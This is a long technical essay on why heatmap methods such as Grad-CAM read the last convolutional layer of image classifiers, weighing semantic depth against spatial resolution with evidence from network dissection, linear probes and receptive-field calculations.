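# Why heatmap methods use the last convolutional layer: semantics against spatial information

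## The claim and the parts of the network it concerns

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "airliner". Most heatmap methods deal with classifiers that are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, using weights that training has adjusted on labelled photographs. A heatmap shows how important each region of the photograph is to one class score, usually as a coloured overlay.

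People use heatmaps to find out whether a classifier has a sound basis for its answers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the widely used Grad-CAM method in *Grad-CAM*. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on further images from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, kept the number per class the same, and got 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

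Heatmap methods usually take their numbers from the last convolutional layer of the network. The standard justification is that deeper layers represent higher-level concepts, and that convolutional layers keep the spatial arrangement of the image while fully connected layers lose it.

### One image through VGG-16

VGG-16 is a classifier with sixteen layers of weights, thirteen of them convolutional and three fully connected. Simonyan and Zisserman trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). Its input is a photograph of 224×224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

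The first convolutional layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights that covers 3×3 positions in every channel of the layer's input, which at this point means 27 weights for the three colours. The layer places the filter over each position of the image in turn, multiplies the values underneath by the weights, and adds up the products and a constant. For filter $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ the result is

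$$z_k(i,j)=b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1}w_{k,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$$

where $x_c$ is channel $c$ of the input, the $w$ are the filter's weights and $b_k$ is the constant. A border of zeros around the input lets the filter sit on the edge pixels too, so the output grid has the same size as the input grid. The grid of values that one filter produces is a feature map, or channel; the first layer turns out 64 of them. Each value then goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone.

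Max-pooling follows two such layers. It divides each feature map into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, which halves the grid's height and width. VGG-16 uses this pattern five times, with two or three convolutional layers before each pooling step. The grid shrinks while the number of channels grows to 512.

The last convolutional layer in the network is conv5_3, the third in the fifth group. Its output is a grid of 14×14 positions with 512 channels. Neighbouring positions are 16 image pixels apart, a distance called the stride. The value in the top left corner of a feature map still corresponds to the top left of the photograph, although the region of the image that can affect it (its receptive field) is much wider than 16 pixels. One more pooling layer reduces the output to 7×7×512, or 25,088 values.

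Then the grid ends. The next layer is fully connected: each of its 4,096 units has a separate weight for every one of the 25,088 values. Unit $m$ computes

$$z_m=b_m+\sum_{k=1}^{512}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7}w_{m,k}(i,j)\,x_k(i,j)$$

The formula for the convolutional layer gives one result for each position $(i, j)$. The first fully connected layer sums over $i$ and $j$, so its output is a list of 4,096 numbers, none of them tied to a particular place in the photograph. This layer alone holds about 103 million weights, three quarters of the network's 138 million parameters. A second fully connected layer of 4,096 units follows, then a third with 1,000 units, one per class. The outputs of the third layer are the class scores, or logits. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentiated scores.

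A fully connected unit of this kind does the same arithmetic as a 7×7 filter on a 7×7 grid, where the filter fits in only one position. At test time, Simonyan and Zisserman ran the same weights as filters over larger images, which gave a grid of scores for each class, and averaged each grid. So the layer outputs a single list only because the input size is fixed to match it.

### How ResNet-50 ends

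Not every network has VGG-16's large fully connected layers. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built ResNet-50 from residual blocks, groups of convolutional layers whose output the network adds to the block's input. Only one of its fifty layers of weights is fully connected. The grid shrinks mostly because some filters move two positions at a time, and by the last convolution it has halved once more than in VGG-16. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses the network, lists the final sizes in a table as 7×7×2048 before pooling, 1×1×2048 after it, and then 1,000 scores.

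| Grid | Stride (image pixels) | Channels in VGG-16 | Channels in ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 1 | 64 | none at this size |
| 112×112 | 2 | 128 | 64 |
| 56×56 | 4 | 256 | 256 |
| 28×28 | 8 | 512 | 512 |
| 14×14 | 16 | 512 (conv5_3) | 1,024 |
| 7×7 | 32 | 512 (after the last pooling) | 2,048 (last residual block) |
| no grid | – | 4,096, then 4,096, then 1,000 | 2,048, then 1,000 |

The pooling at the end of ResNet-50 is global average pooling: it replaces each of the 2,048 feature maps by the mean of its 49 values. One fully connected layer, with about two million weights, then computes the class scores. If $A_k$ is the $k$-th feature map, the score for class $c$ is

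$$S_c=b_c+\sum_{k=1}^{2048}w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7}A_k(i,j)$$

The common statement that fully connected layers lose the spatial layout is true of VGG-16 and its relatives. In ResNet-50, averaging removes the grid before the fully connected layer. The practical conclusion is the same, because the last place with a grid is still the output of the last convolutional stage.

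### The argument in steps

Selvaraju and colleagues give their reason for the choice of layer in a few lines. They cite earlier work for the view that deeper representations capture higher-level visual content, add that convolutional layers retain spatial information which fully connected layers lose, and conclude that Selvaraju and colleagues can expect the last convolutional layers to offer the "best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

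1. Deeper layers represent higher-level concepts (object parts, say, where early layers respond to edges).
2. Convolutional layers keep the spatial layout, the arrangement of values on a grid whose positions correspond to positions in the image.
3. Fully connected layers lose that layout.
4. So the last convolutional layer is the best place to read the network for a heatmap.

Parts of this reasoning are older than Grad-CAM. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced an earlier heatmap method, class activation mapping (CAM), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They had already written there that convolutional units can localise objects and that this ability is lost once fully connected layers do the classifying. Birchfield (2026) still uses the reasoning in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes produced largely with an AI model. He recommends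 the last convolutional layer because its maps tend to carry more information about the class than the gradients of individual pixels do. This compares the last layer with the input image, but not with the other twelve convolutional layers of a VGG-16.

Step 4 is hard to justify against the other twelve convolutional layers. If steps 1 to 3 are true, they give a good reason not to read a fully connected layer, since a heatmap needs positions and a plain list has none. Among the convolutional layers, however, semantics rise with depth while the grid gets coarser. The last layer is the best compromise only if the gain in semantics outweighs the loss of resolution all the way to that layer. Steps 1 to 3 include no measure of either quantity and no common scale for comparing them.

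Some pairs of layers present no conflict. All three convolutional layers in VGG-16's fifth group have 14×14 positions, so if step 1 holds, conv5_3 is a better choice than conv5_1, setting aside its somewhat wider receptive field. The conflict arises between groups. The last layer of the fourth group, conv4_3, has 784 positions at a stride of 8 pixels, while conv5_3 has 196 at a stride of 16. A bird 30 pixels wide spans about four cells in conv4_3, two in conv5_3, and roughly one in the last layer of ResNet-50.

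Zhou and colleagues met this trade-off when they adapted GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier from 2014 whose last grid is 7×7. They removed its final stages, leaving a 14×14 grid, then added one new convolutional layer and global average pooling and trained the result further on ImageNet. The shortened network was worse at classification, with the right class missing from its top five guesses for 13.2% of validation images, against 11.3% for the full GoogLeNet. But it was better at locating the object. When a correct box was also required, its top-five error was 43.0%, against 49.3% for the full network. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the coarse 7×7 grid. That is the most likely explanation, though the new layer and the extra training could account for some of it. The comparison is also between two networks, each mapped at its own last convolutional layer, rather than between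 two depths of one network. It still shows that extra depth can do more harm by lowering resolution than it does good, at least when the aim is to draw boxes.

Selvaraju and colleagues only "expect" step 4 to hold, and they don't rely on deduction alone. They report in a footnote to the later version of their paper that Grad-CAM maps got progressively worse as they moved to earlier convolutional layers. Step 4 is therefore better read as a hypothesis about particular networks than as a conclusion from steps 1 to 3.

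### Best by which standard

Testing that hypothesis requires defining "best", and two definitions are in use. Localisation is how well a heatmap matches the annotated position of an object. Faithfulness is how well the heatmap matches what the network used, whether or not that was the object.

To measure localisation, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece, and compared it with the box human annotators had drawn. Grad-CAM's top-five localisation error with VGG-16 was 46.4%. To measure faithfulness, they needed a reference that did not depend on anyone's idea of where the object was, so they used occlusion, which involves covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how far the class score moves. They then checked whether the patches that changed the score most also ranked highest in the heatmap.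 Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for the earlier CAM method, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM did better than its rivals, but 0.254 is still weak agreement. Occlusion is also only a rough guide to what a network uses, because a grey patch is unusual in a photograph and may change the score for that reason.

The two standards need not rank methods in the same order. CAM had the lower top-five localisation error of the two, 45.1% against Grad-CAM's 46.4%, and the lower agreement with occlusion. (CAM requires a modified version of VGG-16, so this is not a comparison on one and the same network.)

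Birchfield's notes describe a cleaner case, in which he trained a small network to tell cats from cars and put a white square of 5×5 pixels in the top left corner of every car image in the training set, but no cat image. The network learned to use the square. It classified 98.0% of test images correctly when the square was present and 63.0% when it was absent. On the marked images, the peak of the Grad-CAM map always fell inside the square, while for a network trained without squares it never did. Such a map is useless for locating cars, but it correctly shows what the network relied on. Birchfield also found that on images without a square, the peak still fell in the empty corner 92% of the time. He takes this as a point in Grad-CAM's favour, because the map reveals the shortcut even when the square is missing. It could equally mean that the map no longer depended on what was in the image,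 and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Evidence that a layer produces good boxes is therefore not automatically evidence that its heatmap shows what determined the network's output, or vice versa. A finer grid, for example, could improve the boxes without making the heatmap more faithful to the network.

### Which output counts as the last

The phrase "last convolutional layer" is ambiguous. In VGG-16, it can refer to the output before or after the final pooling layer. Selvaraju and colleagues name conv5_3 and give the heatmap's size as 14×14, so they use the output before pooling. *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the documentation of a popular PyTorch package of heatmap methods, lists `model.features[-1]` as a common choice for VGG. In PyTorch's standard VGG-16, this is the pooling layer, so the map has 7×7 cells. The same ambiguity arises in AlexNet,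 which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Its last convolutional layer has a 13×13 grid, which the following pooling layer reduces to 6×6, according to Li and Johnson's Stanford lecture slides (2018).

In ResNet-50, a heatmap method can use activations from inside the last residual block or the block's output. The block passes its input $x$ through three convolutional layers to get $F(x)$, then applies a ReLU to $F(x)+x$. Strictly, the last convolution produces only $F(x)$, the correction that the block makes to its input. The classifier receives the sum, and software usually uses the sum too, sometimes under a label that suggests otherwise. For example, Salesforce's *Grad-CAM for image classification (PyTorch)* requires a "target convolutional layer" but passes `layer4[-1]`, the entire block, in its example.

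For both networks, "the last convolutional layer" can mean the deepest output that is still a grid, taken after any addition and ReLU but before the pooling or flattening that feeds the classifier. This gives a heatmap of 196 cells for VGG-16 and 49 for ResNet-50.

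## Whether deeper layers represent higher-level concepts

Selvaraju and colleagues relied on two earlier works for step 1 of the argument, that deeper layers represent higher-level concepts. One, by Mahendran and Vedaldi, reconstructs images from a layer's values and is mostly evidence about how much of the picture each layer keeps. The other is a review of representation learning, the study of how programs can learn useful descriptions of data instead of using hand-made ones.

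A layer might be called "higher-level" because its values stay nearly the same when an object turns or the light changes (invariance), because a very simple classifier can pick out the right class from those values, or because individual channels match things people have words for, such as wheels, grass or dogs. These properties need not occur together. For example, a channel for grass is easy to name but is little help in telling a sheep from a cow. Some mixture of colour and curl might separate the two very well, even though we have no word for it.

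### Why depth might produce abstraction

The review *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives two reasons to want depth. One is that a deep network can reuse the outputs of one layer by combining them in many ways in the next, and the number of paths through the network can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For some families of functions, this makes a deep network exponentially more efficient than one that is too shallow.

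The other reason is abstraction. More abstract concepts can often be built from less abstract ones, as a car can be built from wheels and windows. Abstract concepts are also generally invariant to small local changes in the input. Convolutional networks have some of this invariance by design, because max-pooling gives the same output when a strong value moves by one position within its block. Images in a category such as "car" vary widely, so a feature that responds to all of them could be a better predictor than one that responds to a particular edge.

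Bengio and colleagues write that deep networks "can potentially" lead to more abstract features, and they list the hierarchy of concepts among the assumptions a designer may build into a learning program. They don't measure whether training produces such a hierarchy in an image classifier, or which layer represents each kind of concept.

They also warn against treating invariance as the whole goal, because an invariant feature discards the variation it ignores. They would rather have a network disentangle the factors behind an image, so that pose, lighting and identity each remain available in separate values. An object's class usually doesn't depend on its position in the photograph, so a layer completely invariant to everything irrelevant to the class would also be invariant to position and couldn't be used to make a heatmap.

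### What excites each layer

The familiar picture of early layers detecting edges and later layers detecting objects owes much to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus trained a close relative of AlexNet, with five convolutional layers, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. To see what had caused one strong value in a layer, they set all the other values in that layer to zero and ran the network backwards to the pixels. At each max-pooling step they put the value back where the maximum had been, and at each convolution they applied flipped versions of the same filters. This produced an image of the pattern that had caused the value. They did this for the nine strongest responses of each of a random selection of channels in layers 2 to 5.

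Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 had channels for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had channels for whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs. The nine photographs for one layer-5 channel seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

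Zeiler and Fergus also tested invariance by shifting, enlarging and rotating five images. Small changes to an image greatly altered the values of layer 1 but altered those of layer 7 much less. Rotation still changed the network's output, except for objects with rotational symmetry. But layer 7 is fully connected, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the invariance is already present in the last convolutional layer.

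Another of their tests does cover layer 5. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of each face, and measured how much the pattern of rising and falling values in the layer differed between dogs. In layer 5 the difference was between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and nose, and 0.107 for patches in random places. In layer 7 the figures were about 0.069 and 0.073. So covering a left eye has a fairly consistent effect on layer 5 across dogs, and most of the contrast with random patches is gone by layer 7. Five photographs are very few, but the result suggests that layer 5 holds the sort of content a heatmap needs.

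The reconstructions are weaker evidence than they look. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, objects that interpreting such images is subjective and usually rests on the researchers' own inspection. The images may also be sharp partly because the method uses the positions of the maxima recorded during max-pooling. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) applied the method to a network without max-pooling, which has no such positions to record, and got no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers.

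The part of an image that activates a channel most strongly also may not be the part that most affects the predicted class. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest layer-5 channel responded to the lettering on a car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

### Counting the channels that match a concept

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) paid raters to interpret the channels of two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One was trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each channel, raters looked at the 60 image regions that activated it most, named the common theme, marked the regions that didn't fit, and put the theme into one of six groups ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. About 60% of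 the channels in each layer had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of the regions.

Among those channels, simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the late ones. But in the ImageNet network, the share of object parts was highest around the fourth convolutional layer.

The scene network is the more surprising case because it was trained without object labels. Its last convolutional layer still had 15 channels for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each tuned to a different appearance. The number of channels per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurred in scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling scenes apart. Nameable concepts seem to appear in the network because they help with the training task. They don't account for the whole layer, though, since 115 of its 256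 channels detected no object.

Raters are slow, and Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with a score. They assembled a collection of images with annotations for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each channel they found the threshold that its values exceed at only 0.5% of positions, and enlarged its feature map to the size of the image. The score compares $M_k(x)$, the pixels of image $x$ where channel $k$ is above its threshold, with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that annotators labelled as concept $c$:

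$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This is the intersection over union, the shared area divided by the combined area. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. But the high activation threshold keeps scores down because it leaves few positions active. A channel active at 0.5% of positions can score at most 0.1 against a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, even if every active position is correct. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks rank.

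To check the score, the group also collected human descriptions of every channel in an AlexNet trained on scenes. The breakdown by layer comes from Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*:

| Raters' description of the channel | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or texture | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
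| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| No valid description | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |
| All channels | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

The share of object channels rises from 2% in conv1 to 45% in conv5, while the share of colour and texture channels falls from 57% to 14%. The change is gradual. More than a quarter of conv3's channels are already object channels, and conv4 has a greater number of them than conv5, though it is also a larger layer. Raters accepted the automatic labels for 37% of the interpretable channels in conv1 and 71% in conv5, so the score is least reliable in the early layers.

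VGG-16, GoogLeNet and the 152-layer ResNet also had more object and scene detectors in their higher layers. But depth alone doesn't produce these detectors. In AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as restoring the colour of grey photographs, the last convolutional layer had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, dissected a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene, this time using 1,825 concepts and a segmentation program instead of human annotations. Channels in conv5_3 matched 51 object classes, against 28 in conv5_1. The two layers have the same grid, so the additional classes involve no loss of resolution, which supports choosing the last layer within a group. But channels in conv5_3 matched 22 object parts, against 25 in conv5_1, the most in any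 layer. The difference is small, but Selvaraju and colleagues give "object parts" as their example of what the last layers respond to.

A channel could match a concept without affecting the classification, so the 2020 study removed channels by setting their output to zero. The four channels in conv5_3 that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Without the 20 most important channels it fell to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed. With only those 20 of the 512 channels, accuracy for ski resorts was 77.7%. The network evidently depends on a few channels for each class, and several of the important ones match concepts relevant to the class. The experiment covered only conv5_3, so it can't show that earlier layers work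 differently.

### How far the names can be trusted

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, reject the term "object detector". They ran AlexNet on 721,536 photographs that it classifies correctly and treated each of several thousand units as a detector for its best class. The most selective units missed many members of the class, responded to many images outside it, or both. Channels in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors did no better. Looking only at a channel's 60 strongest responses can mislead, because all 60 could be to lamps even if the channel responds weakly to most other lamps.

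Both sides can be right, because a channel can carry real information about a concept and still be a poor detector of it on its own. One channel in the 2020 dissection matched aeroplanes in scene photographs, and a threshold on it separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (the average of the accuracy on aeroplanes and on everything else). If both accuracies were 85.6%, then in a set of 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, the channel would detect one or both of the two aeroplanes and wrongly flag about 144 of the other images.

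Some channels also respond to more than one thing. In GoogLeNet, Bau and colleagues found a channel for horses and dogs and another for jets and white ellipsoids. They call these generalisations of a concept. That is reasonable for horses and dogs, but jets and white ellipsoids share little beyond outline and colour. Such channels are consistent with what Bengio and colleagues call a distributed representation, in which each concept involves many features and each feature helps represent many concepts.

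A layer can lose most of its nameable channels and remain just as good for classification. "Network Dissection" (2017) replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation $Q$ that loses no information. If $f(x)$ is the original layer and $g$ the rest of the network, then the rotated layer is $r=Qf(x)$, and a network that computes $g(Q^{T}r)$ gives exactly the same outputs as the original. After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one channel fell by 80%. The longer version of the study also retrained the fully connected layers on rotated and unrotated features, and accuracy was 51.7% and 51.9%, respectively.

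The same algebra applies to Grad-CAM. At each position, the method adds up the values of all the channels, each multiplied by a weight $\alpha_k$ that it derives from the gradient of the class score (the rate at which the score changes with the channel's values). Rotating the channels rotates the weights in the same way. If $A(i,j)$ is the list of channel values at one position, then

$$(Q\alpha)\cdot(QA(i,j))=\alpha\cdot A(i,j)$$

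and the heatmap is identical. Nameable channels may help a person to understand the network, but a Grad-CAM heatmap doesn't depend on them. For the choice of layer, it matters more how well the values predict the class.

### How well each layer predicts the class

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) measured this directly with linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$ from one layer's values $h$, using its own weights $W$ and constants $b$. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe classifies accurately, the classes are linearly separable, or nearly so, in that layer.

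In one experiment, a probe was placed after each residual block of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A probe given only the input image was wrong for 99% of validation images. After the last block of each of the network's four stages, the error was 88%, 76%, 51% and 31%. The error fell at every block but one, where it rose by one percentage point.

Part of the fall in error occurs because later probes receive more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each feature map over all its positions, which leaves three numbers at the input, 256 in the first stage and 2,048 in the last. But the comparison within a stage is fair. All six blocks of the third stage have 1,024 channels on a 14×14 grid, and the error still drops from 77% at the first block to 51% at the last.

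The probes measure one side of the trade-off in step 4. Moving from the end of the third stage to the end of the fourth reduces the error by 20 percentage points and the number of positions from 196 to 49. There is still no common scale for comparing the lower error with the loss of positions. A probe on pooled values also can't show whether the evidence for a class lies at the right place on the grid.

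The deeper layers don't contain more information about the class. Each layer computes its values from the previous layer's output alone, so by a standard theorem, the data processing inequality,

$$I(C;H_{l+1})\le I(C;H_l)$$

where $C$ is the class, $H_l$ the values of layer $l$, and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. What improves with depth is the form of the information. Training puts pressure on the final layer to make the classes linearly separable, and the earlier layers become more separable as a by-product.

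Better prediction from deeper layers does not prove that a network has learned any concepts. Alain and Bengio also put probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, with random weights. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% over the layers, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU.

On photographs outside the training collection, the fully connected layers can be more predictive than the last convolutional layer. Zeiler and Fergus trained linear classifiers on the layers of their ImageNet network to recognise the classes in two other collections. On Caltech-101, accuracy rose from 44.8% with layer 1 to 76.6% with layer 4 and 86.2% with layer 5, the last convolutional layer, and was 85.5% with layer 7, which is fully connected. On the larger Caltech-256, it rose from 24.6% with layer 1 to 51.3% with layer 4, 65.6% with layer 5 and 71.7% with layer 7. A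 heatmap method needs only the most predictive layer that has a spatial grid, and for both collections that was the last convolutional layer.

Features in deeper layers are also more closely tied to the training task. Zhou and colleagues ran the same 200,000 images, half of objects and half of scenes, through a network trained on objects and another trained on scenes, then picked out the 100 images that activated each layer most. In the second pooling layer, 55% of these images showed objects for the object network and 47% for the scene network. In the second fully connected layer, the figures were 78% and 24%.

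### What the predictive features consist of

A feature that predicts "cat" need not represent the shape of a cat. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave a standard ResNet-50 an image that combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The network's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, whereas people go by the shape. When the researchers trained the same architecture on a stylised version of ImageNet, it learned to rely on shape instead. Both networks had the same number of layers, so what the deep layers respond to depends heavily on the training images.

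This result is compatible with the many object channels that Network Dissection found in the last layer, though the two may seem to conflict. A dog's fur occupies the same pixels as the dog, so a channel that responds only to fur will overlap with the "dog" annotation and can receive that label even if it is insensitive to the animal's shape.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that has no access to large shapes. Their BagNet, a simple variant of ResNet-50, classifies an image from small patches and ignores how they are arranged. With patches of 33×33 pixels, each about 2% of a standard input image, the correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of images. With patches of 17×17 pixels, it matched AlexNet. Brendel and Bethge suggest that later networks improved on older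 patch-based methods mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy. However, their result shows only that small patches are enough to reach this accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 has access to larger structures and may use them.

Zhou and colleagues, who introduced CAM, had drawn a similar conclusion. They ranked the channels of the last convolutional layer by their weight for each class. The leading channels for "Lakeland terrier" included one that responded to dogs' faces and one that responded to body fur, while those for "living room" responded to objects such as sofas, tables and fireplaces. They inferred that the network learns a bag of words, in which each channel is a word and the class depends on which words occur.

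The evidence supports a narrower version of step 1, which is that among the layers that still have a grid, the last one usually makes the training classes easiest to predict with a linear classifier. This is a good reason to compute a class heatmap there, but not to read the heatmap as a map of human concepts. If a Grad-CAM map for "Lakeland terrier" is brightest on the animal's flank, the network may have used the dog's body, or just a patch of wiry fur that would have raised the class score as much on a rug.

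## How much spatial layout convolutional layers keep

Predictive values are useful in a heatmap only if their positions on the grid match the positions of the evidence in the photograph. Step 2 of the argument, that convolutional layers keep the spatial layout, is meant to ensure this. A single convolutional layer preserves the match almost exactly, but the match becomes less exact over the thirteen convolutional layers and four pooling layers that lead to the output of conv5_3 in VGG-16.

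### What happens when the image shifts

Step 2 rests on a property called translation equivariance. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, define it as follows: shifting the input and then applying an operation gives the same result as applying the operation and then shifting the output. If $f$ is the operation and $T_d$ shifts a grid by $d$ positions,

$$f(T_d\,x)=T_d\,f(x)$$

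A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so if a dog moves eight pixels to the right, the first layer's response to it moves eight pixels to the right as well. ReLU treats each value separately and doesn't disturb this. (A class score should be invariant to such a move, but a heatmap has to move with the dog.)

Pooling breaks equivariance. For example, max-pooling in blocks of two turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row one place to the right, with the last number re-entering on the left, changes the output to 1, 1, 1, 1, which is not a shifted copy of the original output. Shifting the row two places gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the original output shifted by one.

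*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) splits max-pooling into two operations to show where shift equivariance is lost. Taking the largest value in a window at every position preserves equivariance, but then discarding every second result breaks it. Average pooling and strided convolution have the same problem. The paper proposes blurring the values before discarding any, so that it matters less which ones are kept. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) argues that blurring makes the output more stable but not strictly equivariant.

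Four pooling layers come before conv5_3, so its grid can move by a whole number of positions only when the image shifts by a multiple of 16 pixels. A shift of 8 pixels changes the values in the grid. Islam and colleagues shifted ImageNet photographs at random by up to 8 pixels and found that an 18-layer ResNet predicted the same class 89.5% of the time, or 90.5% with blurred pooling. This is only indirect evidence about the grid, because a feature map can change a good deal without changing the predicted class.

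The border of zeros around each layer's input also breaks equivariance. At the edge, a filter multiplies some of its weights by these zeros, so a dog's ear there can produce a different response from the same ear in the middle. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reports that networks learn absolute position from this padding. Islam and colleagues trained a small module on the values of a frozen network and report that it could predict image coordinates at many of the network's stages. A value in a feature map may therefore be high partly because of its position on the grid.

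### How much of the image one value can depend on

Equivariance puts no limit on the region that can affect a single value. To work out that region, the receptive field, one needs two numbers for each layer $l$: the width $r_l$ of the receptive field and the accumulated stride $j_l$, both in image pixels. With filter size $k_l$ and the layer's own stride $s_l$,

$$r_l=r_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\,j_{l-1},\qquad j_l=j_{l-1}\,s_l,\qquad r_0=j_0=1$$

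A filter of width $k_l$ covers $k_l$ neighbouring values of the previous layer. The outermost two are $k_l-1$ steps apart, each step is $j_{l-1}$ pixels long, and every value brings its own receptive field of width $r_{l-1}$. Pooling layers follow the same rule. For VGG-16, whose convolutions have $k=3$ and $s=1$ and whose pooling layers have $k=2$ and $s=2$, the sum goes like this:

| Layers | $j_{l-1}$ | Pixels added | Receptive field afterwards |
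|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 and conv1_2 | 1 | 2 × 2 | 5 |
| pooling | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| conv2_1 and conv2_2 | 2 | 2 × 4 | 14 |
| pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| conv3_1 to conv3_3 | 4 | 3 × 8 | 40 |
| pooling | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| conv4_1 to conv4_3 | 8 | 3 × 16 | 92 |
| pooling | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| conv5_1 to conv5_3 | 16 | 3 × 32 | 196 |

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derive an equivalent formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* by working backwards from the output. They list a receptive field of 212 pixels for VGG-16 because they include the final pooling layer, which adds 16 pixels.

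In a heatmap from conv5_3, each cell appears as a patch about 16 pixels wide, but its value can depend on a square 196 pixels wide, called its receptive field. That square has 150 times the area of the patch and, for a cell in the middle of the grid, covers 77% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. The receptive fields of two cells side by side share 180 of their 196 columns of pixels.

Araujo and colleagues also give formulas for where each receptive field lies. If the cells in a row of conv5_3 are numbered from 0, these formulas place the receptive field of cell $u$ from pixel $16u-90$ to pixel $16u+105$. Its centre is at $16u+7.5$, which is also the middle of the cell's patch on the heatmap. Only the four cells numbered 6 or 7 in both directions have receptive fields that stay inside the photograph, so padding can affect the other 192 of the 196 cells.

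The last grid of ResNet-50 has a stride of 32 pixels and a receptive field of 483, more than twice the width of the 224-pixel photograph, so each of its 49 cells can depend on every pixel. In one common implementation, the receptive fields are centred at pixels 2, 34, 66 and so on up to 194, according to figures from Araujo and colleagues. A heatmap stretched evenly over the photograph has its cell centres at 15.5, 47.5 and so on, 13.5 pixels further down and to the right. This shift is less than half a cell, but it could matter for a small object.

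### Which pixels matter most

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the output more than pixels near its edge. If they all had the same influence, a heatmap from ResNet-50 would carry no information about location. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explained the difference in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measuring a pixel's influence as the partial derivative of the output value with respect to that pixel. A pixel at the centre can reach the output along many paths through the layers, while a pixel in the corner has only one. The number of paths across the receptive field follows roughly a bell curve, for the same reason that the distribution of the total of many dice does.

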